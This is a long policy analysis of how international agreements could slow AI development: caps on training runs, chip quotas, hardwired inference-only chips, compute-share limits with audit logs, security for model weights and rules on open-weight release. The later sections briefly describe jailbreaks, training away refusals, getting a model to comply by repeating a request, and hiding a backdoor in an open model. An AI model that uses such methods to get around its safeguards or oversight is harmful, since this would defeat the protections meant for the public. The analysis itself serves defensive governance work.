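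*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that such networks have no single operator whom a government could order to stop. It also quotes one sceptic, Mueller, who sees AI compute as "just distributed computing" that no government could realistically control as a whole. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent cheat might get round the traffic checks. A cap of 10^26 is much harder to evade this way than a cap of 10^24, but it also restrains much less.

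### Does a cap slow the race?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the clearest quantitative case that limiting compute would slow AI progress. It uses the "time horizon" measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper assumes that longer horizons come from more training compute and better algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Under these assumptions, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

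They applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown would delay models that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and models that complete them 80% of the time by seven years. They checked one part of the model against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and it fitted reasonably well, but they do not regard the evidence as decisive.

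Their result is about all the compute a developer uses for research and training, and a cap on each run would not limit most of that compute. A company with 100,000 H100s could do more than eight runs of 10^24 FLOP every day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes about 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, following an earlier estimate by Whitfill and others. If a cap froze the size of runs while experiments kept growing as before, the model of Whitfill and colleagues would imply that progress slows by about half.

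The effect might be larger, because a cap would also block big experiments, which are themselves training runs. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Under a cap, developers could not run the large tests needed to identify the ones that fail.

Followers would also have less to copy under a cap. Catch-up rates are high partly because followers learn from the leader's models, both by distilling them and by seeing what is possible. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute. Shared improvements in methods contributed a factor of only 7.5, while the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The analysis leaves out reasoning models, so it may understate recent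 software gains. If it is roughly right, a cap would slow the frontier a good deal and the followers much less, until they caught up with the last models trained before the cap.

The main reason to doubt all this, according to Tadepalli, is that AI systems could do AI research themselves, which would take inference compute. Tadepalli asks whether progress could then keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff. For that to happen, AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and to do them with less and less compute, fast enough that a score for each is above 1. The estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both have wide ranges that extend below 1. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability that it will happen. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains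 accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

Neither model settles the question, because each leaves out the main effect in the other. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli leaves out any bottleneck from training or experimental compute, which a cap would tighten. It seems clear, though, that a cap on run size alone frees chips that developers can use to run AI researchers.

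At the table's rates, developers would need about four years at 3x a year, two and a half at 6x, or little more than one at 60x before a capped 10^24 run matched a 10^26 run from the day the cap began. During that time the leaders could still improve their existing models within the limit on later training and run them for longer. But no party could openly train a much larger successor, so none would need to rush one out because a rival was about to. The cap would therefore delay the race, though only fairly briefly if the higher estimates are right. It wouldn't stop anyone from buying chips. A party with 100,000 H100s that left the agreement could finish a 10^26 run in under twelve days, so its rivals would have reason to keep building data centres too, unless the agreement also limits chips.

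## Slowing a race with limits on chips and on how they are used

Drafters can limit compute more broadly than by capping individual training runs in three ways. They can set a quota on the chips a party holds or makes, restrict what new chips can do, or limit how much of its compute a developer uses to make models more capable.

### Quotas on chips

A quota has to specify whether it covers the chips a party holds or the chips it makes, because new production adds to the existing stock. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that compute doubles every six months, or 4x a year. Suppose the stock grows more slowly, at 2.5x a year. Then factories made 60% of today's chips in the past twelve months. If the parties held production at that level, the stock would still reach 1.6 times its present size after one year and 2.8 times after three, ignoring chips that break. Without a limit,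 it would reach nearly 16 times its present size after three years. Only a halt in production or a ceiling on holdings would keep the stock where it is.

A quota in H100-equivalents counts only arithmetic speed, so to get the most from its allowance, a party will buy the chips with the best memory and links for that speed. After the Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, navies promptly built cruisers of just that size. The parties could include memory and link speed in the unit as well, and set the conversion ratios in an annex that they revise as new chips appear.

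Existing chips matter more than new ones in the first years of an AI pause. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to get what the agreement forbids. The paper *AI breakout time* proposes designing a pause around it, as negotiators did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal limited centrifuges and enriched uranium so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. Iran had to ship most of its enriched uranium abroad, because the stockpile would have given it a head start even with fewer centrifuges.

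By the same calculation, a quota on AI chips would have to be very low to give rivals a year's warning. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, over four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip counts as one H100, that is 1 to 1.6x10^27 FLOP, and the true figure is probably higher because newer chips are faster. A party with a million H100-equivalents could do 10^27 FLOP in under twelve days. For that to take a year, the quota would have to be about 32,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the number of chips in the Astra run. A quota near present holdings would give rivals almost no warning, and one that gave them a year would require the leading companies to scrap most of their chips or put them in sealed storage.

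Rivals would also have to divide the quota. According to Fithian, China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. Equal quotas would then force deep cuts on American companies while leaving China room to build, and quotas in proportion to present holdings would make China's disadvantage part of the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty gave Britain, the United States and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japanese naval officers resented their share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

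Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a reason for a leader to refuse equal compute quotas. In his model, a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan chose the inputs to describe a scenario and did not estimate them from data, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the number of months. The result suggests that an agreement could start with unequal quotas and bring them closer together only as inspection improves.

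A chip quota based on holdings would also need a baseline date in the past, because announcing a quota encourages hoarding. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, signed in 1987, used 1986 as its baseline year, so a country could not raise its allowance by producing more during the final talks. Each government would have to divide its chip quota among its own companies, which could still race one another within it.

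Gan's model also supports freezing chip stocks when both sides have already agreed to stop training stronger models. Without a freeze, compute keeps growing during the pause while the capability gap stays the same, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a party that cheats can close the gap. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Gan calculates that the two countries can no longer justify the cost of enough monitoring once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, still well short of the five-year pause in "Plan A", a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

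It would also reduce the rush when an agreement ends. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause delays the next milestone by its full length but delays the end of the process by less, because the developer resumes work with more compute than it had before. The paper also cites the AI Futures Project's warning that compute left unused under an agreement could cause very fast progress once the agreement lapsed.

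### The hardwired pause

A chip quota low enough to reassure rivals would also cut the services that run on the same chips. In early October 2026 Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than twenty colleagues published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause to avoid this. States would halt production of chips that can train frontier models and allow production of *inference-only* chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Once enough of these existed, states would phase out the older chips.

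The proposal depends on a difference between training and inference. In training, chips must pass information about errors backwards through the model and share their results after every step. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training a model with a trillion weights therefore takes tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system. Inference only runs the model forwards, which a much smaller group of chips can do, so a designer of inference chips could leave out the operations for updating weights, the fast links between chips, or the ability to load new weights. Holliday told Nautilus that the chips would restrict operations that training needs, and that designers could also make them run only models that had passed safety standards.

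Engineers have already built something close to the most restrictive version. Taalas, a Toronto startup, makes a card called the HC1 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B etched permanently into the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports Taalas's claim that the card generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, though no independent tests had been published. The model has only 8 billion weights, and a model with a trillion would need about 125 such chips at the same density. Chinese researchers have worked on the same idea. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), which proposes a design meant to save energy, has co-authors at the chip company Cambricon.

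Most chips now sold for inference would not convince a suspicious rival that they can't be used for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a developer could probably adapt some of them, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training fairly easily. It rates the feasibility of making chips that are bad enough at training as medium, and estimates that this would take one to four years. Some existing designs may already qualify because they perform operations in an inflexible order, but a state that wanted to train on them would work hard to get around this.

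Drafters should distinguish between a chip that cannot train and a chip that can run only one model. In reinforcement learning, the practice attempts are inference, and in the INTELLECT-2 run they took four-fifths of the compute. Someone evading the limits could run the attempts on ordinary inference-only chips and hide only the training chips needed for the other fifth. Ord (2025) similarly argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect of growing inference compute depends on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train models inside the lab. Chips etched with a single model mostly close this route because they cannot load the new weights that training produces. A small gap remains because one such chip, the HC1, has memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, and someone could train those on other hardware.

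Holliday suggests a pause of perhaps ten years. In a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, he, Fithian and the economist Barry Eichengreen write that it could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Efficiency could improve a great deal in that time. If the hardware needed for a model as capable as Astra fell 3x a year, the lowest rate in the earlier table, the requirement would drop from 100,000 chips to about two after ten years. Even if it halved only every 14 months, the slow end of the range that Ho and colleagues published in 2024, fewer than 300 chips would be enough. The pause itself would slow these gains, since researchers need training chips to test new training methods, but nobody has measured by how much. A cheat would also need far more chips than this to go beyond Astra.

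Other researchers, like Barnett, respond to the same problem by widening the agreement. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt has to cover compute, algorithms and data together, or progress in one will offset restrictions on another. Under a hardwired pause, approved models could themselves look for better training methods, although they would have few chips to test them on. The columnists would allow some training in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers use the old chips for declared and transparent work. These sites would keep some useful research going but would also produce knowledge that makes cheating easier.

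The early years are the weakest part of the plan. Inference-only chips will take time to produce, and until then the older chips must go on serving customers while inspectors check that nobody is training on them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out what such a check would require. At least one of three measures would have to work:

- Each chip accounts for more than 95% of its computation or memory, leaving too little for secret training.
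- Operators wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run cannot build up progress.
- Inspectors recompute the outputs closely enough that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could carry something hidden.

The author of that analysis knew of no working demonstration that reached any of these thresholds.

Fithian concedes that the verification tools need more development, but he replies that a violation that mattered would tie up more than 100,000 chips for months while their owner pretended to use them for something else. This is persuasive if the violator wants to beat Astra with today's methods. It becomes less persuasive each year as training needs fewer chips, which is a reason to phase out the old chips quickly.

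The columnists also warn that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, that policymakers might run out of patience, and that the companies that own approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented them from exploiting their position. They answer the objection that one side would defect by arguing that the United States and China would be in a repeated game, where each can weigh the gain from cheating now against the losses if the agreement collapsed. The paper studies only the case in which both governments want to pause and need proof that the other has done so. Fithian thinks that outsiders could slow a superpower determined to continue, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than agreeing on one.

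For two governments that want to stop, a hardwired pause would slow the race more than a cap on runs or a chip quota set near present levels. After the phase-out, a party that left the agreement would have to build new chips before it could train a frontier model, so its rivals would have more than a few days to respond. Economic incentives could also help keep the pause in place. Model-specific chips have limited appeal today because companies replace their models often, but buyers would have a reason to want these chips once models stopped changing.

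### Limits on the share of compute spent on capabilities research

A developer can keep its chips and change how it uses them. The AI Futures Project favours this approach, which it calls *pacing*, meaning delaying when developers build AI of a given capability. Lifland, who works there, compares pacing proposals by whether a restriction applies always or only under some condition, which safeguards it requires, which inputs to AI research it limits, and what outsiders would have to verify. For example, a 10% cap on compute for AI research would always apply. A rule that halts training until a risk assessment is satisfactory would be conditional, so one company might have to stop while another continued.

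Lifland argues that limiting research compute delays AI more than postponing training runs does, because a developer that delays a run but continues its research accumulates better methods to use all at once when the run starts. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group to estimate the delays. Postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. These forecasts are highly uncertain and come from advocates of pacing, but they fit the earlier point that a company can do a great deal of research without exceeding a cap on runs.

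Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest requiring companies to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Companies would publish almost all the code and results from the safety research, so they would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety research, and auditors would not have to decide which safety projects secretly improve capabilities.

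Any such rule needs a record of what the chips did. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a log in which a company records each job's chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran the job. For inference, the log also covers the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. For research, it also covers the code, the datasets and references to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. The company converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, then AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs.

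A job counts as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even when it also helps safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define the category precisely, but argue that this matters little as long as nobody can use compute outside it to advance capabilities much.

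About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. A third-party auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires, then move them to documents that carry real liability for false statements, such as financial reports.

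The example company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 2% for serving customers whose conversations it then trains on, or 66% in total. It uses 19% for other customers, 4% for classifiers that watch for misuse and 4% for other research, and 7% is idle. With pacing, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

That is a 3.3-fold cut on the first day, but it slows research by less because additional compute brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so a 3.3-fold cut would reduce the pace by a factor of about 1.8. The company's total compute also keeps growing. The table shows how long it would take for 20% of the larger stock to equal 66% of today's stock, and how far the permitted share would have to fall to preserve the first day's cut. The third row uses the 2.5x case from above, in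 which a year's production equals 60% of today's stock.

| What happens to the company's chips | Time until 20% equals the old 66% | Capabilities compute after two years, against the old level | Share that preserves the cut after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 4x a year | 10 months | 4.8x | 1.3% |
| Grow 2.5x a year | 1.3 years | 1.9x | 3.2% |
| Annual additions stay at last year's level | 3.8 years | 0.67x | 9.1% |
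| No additions | Never | 0.30x | 20% |

The limit would still have some effect after the crossover, since without it the company would be using 3.3 times as much compute for capabilities. But capabilities research would be using as much compute as before the agreement, and the amount would be growing. Lifland and colleagues propose a stricter limit of 5% for capabilities work, but if compute grew 2.5x a year, that research would return to its earlier level in 2.8 years. A share limit meant to hold research down therefore also needs a limit on the stock of chips, or a schedule that reduces the share as the stock grows, though the schedule would soon reach the limits of what auditing can verify.

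Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have a strong incentive to cheat. They particularly worry about companies doing capabilities research on outside computers or classifying capabilities work as something else, even unintentionally. They think that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that declares 20% might be using 26%, which is tolerable, but one that declares 3% might be using 9%, three times the permitted amount. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000, which could do nearly 5x10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so an audit of shares would not be enough to enforce a cap on training runs at 10^26 FLOP.

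Between rival states, the auditor's identity also matters. A private auditor hired by OpenAI will not reassure Beijing. AI Frontiers proposes placing inspectors from both countries inside the laboratories, with broad physical access and read-only access to company messages and work logs. They would catch misclassified work better than a table of chip-hours would, because they could compare a project's label with what its staff wrote about it. Their access would also expose trade secrets, and Gan's calculations leave out the security risks of such openness. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

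Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland replies that the United States should pause research early and then negotiate, because making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China.

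The two also disagree about how much ground the leader would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely on American work. If American companies gave up a large part of their research compute, they would lose less ground than expected, because each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute used and China is short of chips. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead but probably not all of it. One side could therefore plausibly adopt a share limit first, but it could not keep the limit in place alone for many years.

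A share limit is also the easiest of these limits to reverse. A company at 20% can go back to 66% as soon as its engineers reschedule the jobs, without buying any chips. That makes the limit low-risk to try, but a rival would have at most about one disclosure period to notice the change.

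## Preventing misuse by controlling model weights and access

The limits discussed so far bind the companies and states that build frontier models. A criminal or terrorist group instead needs a capable model that someone else has trained and a way around the model's *refusals*, its replies declining harmful requests. The group can download an open-weight model and train it not to refuse, steal the weights of a private model, or open an account with a developer and disguise its purpose.

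Chip quotas and training caps hardly affect any of these routes. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, and a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on only a few, as Barnett points out. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte model. Even a quota of 32,000 H100-equivalents, low enough to give rivals a year's warning, would allow about 2,400 copies, each on its own 13-chip cluster. Inspectors would probably miss clusters this small, since the verification methods of Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude such small users.

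A training cap can prevent the creation of a more dangerous model, but it leaves existing models in place. Chips etched with one approved model would block more routes to misuse, but only once ordinary chips were gone. Of the things an agreement could regulate, model weights and the access that developers sell are closest to the harm.

### How much a model helps an attacker

Rules on weights and access burden many lawful users, so drafters need some idea of how much help a model gives. The best public evidence in biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a working laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus and receiving no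 instruction except safety training. Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without *safety classifiers*, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so this group's access was closer to that of someone who downloads a model's weights than to that of an ordinary customer. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

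Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain that difference (P = 0.059). They also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

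That interval runs from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models have a very large effect on novices. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

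The result doesn't carry over to trained biologists, who could spot the wrong answers, or to the stronger models of 2026. It also leaves out acquiring the materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. It is mainly useful for correcting the impression given by written tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work, but novices using models of about that generation still failed in the laboratory.

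Hacking is done on computers, so computer-based tests resemble it more closely than they resemble lab work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end. The simulated networks have no defenders who respond, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-guarded bank.

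In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This shows that attackers use open models, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without one.

This evidence supports rules against AI-assisted hacking more strongly than rules against novices using AI to work with pathogens. The case for biological rules depends more on how many people one successful attack could kill, and on the chance that the next models will help novices more.

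### Security for private weights

A treaty requiring developers to keep their weights "secure" would mean little without an agreed scale of security. RAND (2024) offers one, based on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. It defines five security levels (SLs) by which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
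|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Software that lets staff use weights but hinders copying; joint approval for sensitive access | 2 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
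| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | 8 |

The treaty should require SL3 to protect model weights from criminals and terrorists. SL2 doesn't protect against disgruntled or bribed employees, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL4 and SL5 matter mainly when the thief is a state, and RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. SL3 looks attainable. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and starting on SL3. The companies don't publish their levels, so this is one person's guess.

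Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave a data center makes them slower to steal. A service that writes 100,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 400 kilobytes of text a second. If the hardware let no more than 500 kilobytes a second leave the building, a thief who took over the whole connection would still need about 23 days to remove a terabyte, though compressing the weights first would shorten that time. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would prevent theft with little effect on customers, while others thought they would disrupt service without preventing theft.

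A standard for protecting model weights doesn't protect the methods used to create them. A later RAND report explains that algorithmic insights exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. This gap is unimportant for criminal groups, which can't use the methods without thousands of chips, but a rival state could use them.

### What theft or release does to later rules

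Once a model's weights leak, any rule that depends on its developer stops working, because the developer can no longer filter requests, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. A pause on training wouldn't stop people who have the weights from continuing to modify them, because they can do so with less compute than inspectors monitor. To restrain the model, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, which Barnett considers substantially harder than restricting training.

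The parties can't fix this by agreeing to delete a model. During training, developers hold copies of the weights on many chips and save versions along the way. A developer could also extract a copy from supposedly secure hardware more easily than an outside thief could. Inspectors can confirm that a declared stock of nerve agent is gone by watching it burn, but watching a file being deleted doesn't show that no other copies exist. Even a government that had erased every copy couldn't prove it, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so no party should give up anything valuable in exchange for a promise to delete.

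Open release currently matters more than theft, because capable open models keep appearing soon after closed ones. In mid-2026 AISI tested two open models on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested them on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. In 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

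The newer figure of four to seven months covers only hacking, and its evidence from simulated networks is weaker because there were few of those tests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It doesn't claim that open models will match the April jumps as quickly. A later British and American test supports that caution. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

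The lag also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If an agreement pauses the training of stronger models but has no rule on release, developers of open models could catch up with the leaders, perhaps within a year, and publish their models. Attackers would then have the capabilities that the pause was meant to contain.

Cost will not deter attackers. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

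### Controls on access

While a developer keeps the weights, it can make its model harder for criminals to misuse. It can check who a customer is before switching on a risky function, train the model to refuse, and run classifiers over requests and answers. It can also monitor accounts for patterns that no single request reveals. *Staged release* gives selected users the model first, so they have time to repair the weaknesses it finds. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work.

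Hacking and biological misuse call for different mixes of these controls. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from a gang attacking the hospital, so a filter tends to block both or neither, and knowing who is asking works better. In biology, few lawful customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer can refuse such requests from everyone except vetted laboratories.

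Each control can be bypassed in known ways. Criminals can steal or borrow a vetted customer's account, and users sometimes find a wording, known as a *jailbreak*, that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. But the developer may notice afterwards and can then fix the problem for every customer at once. Outsiders can't easily judge how often determined attackers succeed, because the developers hold the logs.

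Once someone downloads an open model, its refusals are the only safeguard left, and they are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got it to comply by repeating the request. In the British and American test, Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without pushback.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can instead try to remove the dangerous ability first. Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving hacking material out of the training data balances cost and effect well, though imperfectly. A determined group could try to train the ability back in.

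### The case for open weights

Most people who download open models use them harmlessly and get benefits that a closed service can't offer. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to anybody, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Outside researchers can study open models, as AISI's Model Transparency team does in some of its work. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that open models also lower prices, because any company with servers can sell access to them and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

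Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* presents open models as a check on governments that might interfere with people's access to information. This argument is stronger against a treaty than against a national law, because the United States and China would largely write the treaty's rules, and countries without a frontier developer would depend on American and Chinese companies for every strong model. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty and whether anyone could implement it. A ban could also conflict with Xi's September 2026 offer of a China-led open-source AI network to developing economies, reported by Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

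Defenders of open release also argue that openness alone does not determine a system's risk. Microsoft and Nvidia make this point in a joint paper, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Attackers already have capable open models, so another of the same strength adds little risk.

A rule that delays the release of model weights should apply only to models stronger than those already available. Privacy, low prices and most research don't require the newest capabilities, so such a rule would preserve most of the benefits of open weights. The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish weights on a schedule, but it would first require each model to pass independent risk evaluations.

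Being able to inspect an open model doesn't mean users will find a backdoor in it. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, and thought that almost none of the tools companies run today would detect it. The Microsoft and Nvidia paper recommends cryptographic signatures, which prove that a file is the one the developer published but not that it is harmless.

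Open models help defenders as well as attackers, and delaying their release gives defenders time to prepare using closed models. But four to seven months is short for organisations that rarely update their systems. According to RAND, the SamSam ransomware attacks between 2015 and 2018 were still exploiting flaws from 2010 to 2012. For organisations that don't use the delay to fix their systems, it only postpones attacks.

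### A treaty clause and how it could fail

The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models are among the most popular open ones, outlined part of a release rule for itself in a policy posted on 3 December 2026. The policy rates each model's risk in hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. If DeepSeek intends to release a model openly, it would test the model without the protections that its own service adds. DeepSeek may publish a model weaker than the best existing open model (level L1) after routine evaluation. If a model equals or beats the best open model but is below the frontier (L2), DeepSeek must first analyse it against a set of red lines. If a model reaches the frontier in at least one area (L3), DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis shows an adequate safety margin.

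TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported DeepSeek's policy on 4 December. The document was gone from the company's website the same day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relied on copies saved by readers. Under the policy, DeepSeek would also have judged its own margin and recorded it internally.

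The levels compare each model with others, so every L2 release raises the standard for the next L1. If all developers followed the policy, open models could gradually reach any ability without any single release looking like a large change. A treaty therefore needs at least one fixed ceiling, such as the ability to complete a specified simulated attack without help.

A workable clause might read roughly as follows:

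1. Before a developer begins a training run above 10^25 FLOP, its government notifies the other parties. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the line is 10^23 FLOP, as it was in Executive Order 14110.
2. The developer protects the weights at SL3 or better from the first saved version onwards.
3. Testers try to train away the refusals, then run agreed hacking and biology tests. The developer may publish the weights only if the model stays below the fixed ceiling.
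4. For abilities above the ceiling, the developer checks each customer's identity, keeps logs and closes accounts that show signs of misuse.
5. A government tells the other parties within three days if it suspects a theft.

Other parties could check much of this from outside. They would see a forbidden release as soon as it happened, and could download the model and test it. They could also pose as customers to find out whether the identity checks and refusals work. Weight security is the hardest to check, because outsiders who inspect the storage may learn how to break into it.

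The clause would fail if a capable developer stayed outside it, since a single release makes a model available to everyone. China would have to join, because its companies supply most of the popular open models. It may be more willing than it was, since in October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Anyone abroad can download a published model, so such a ban would in effect cover open release too. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The most likely ones seem to be large download sites and cloud companies. Removing a model from them would inconvenience casual users much more than a group that had already saved a copy.

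The tests could also pass a model that later becomes dangerous, because anyone can keep improving an open model after its release. Like a compute threshold, the ceiling therefore needs a safety margin, which will hold back some harmless models.

Finally, a state could abandon this clause and publish every model it holds the same day, whereas a state that abandons a chip quota needs time to build or train something. Its main reason not to publish them is that doing so would give its best models to its rivals as well as to criminals.

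## Keeping AI capability from countries outside the agreement

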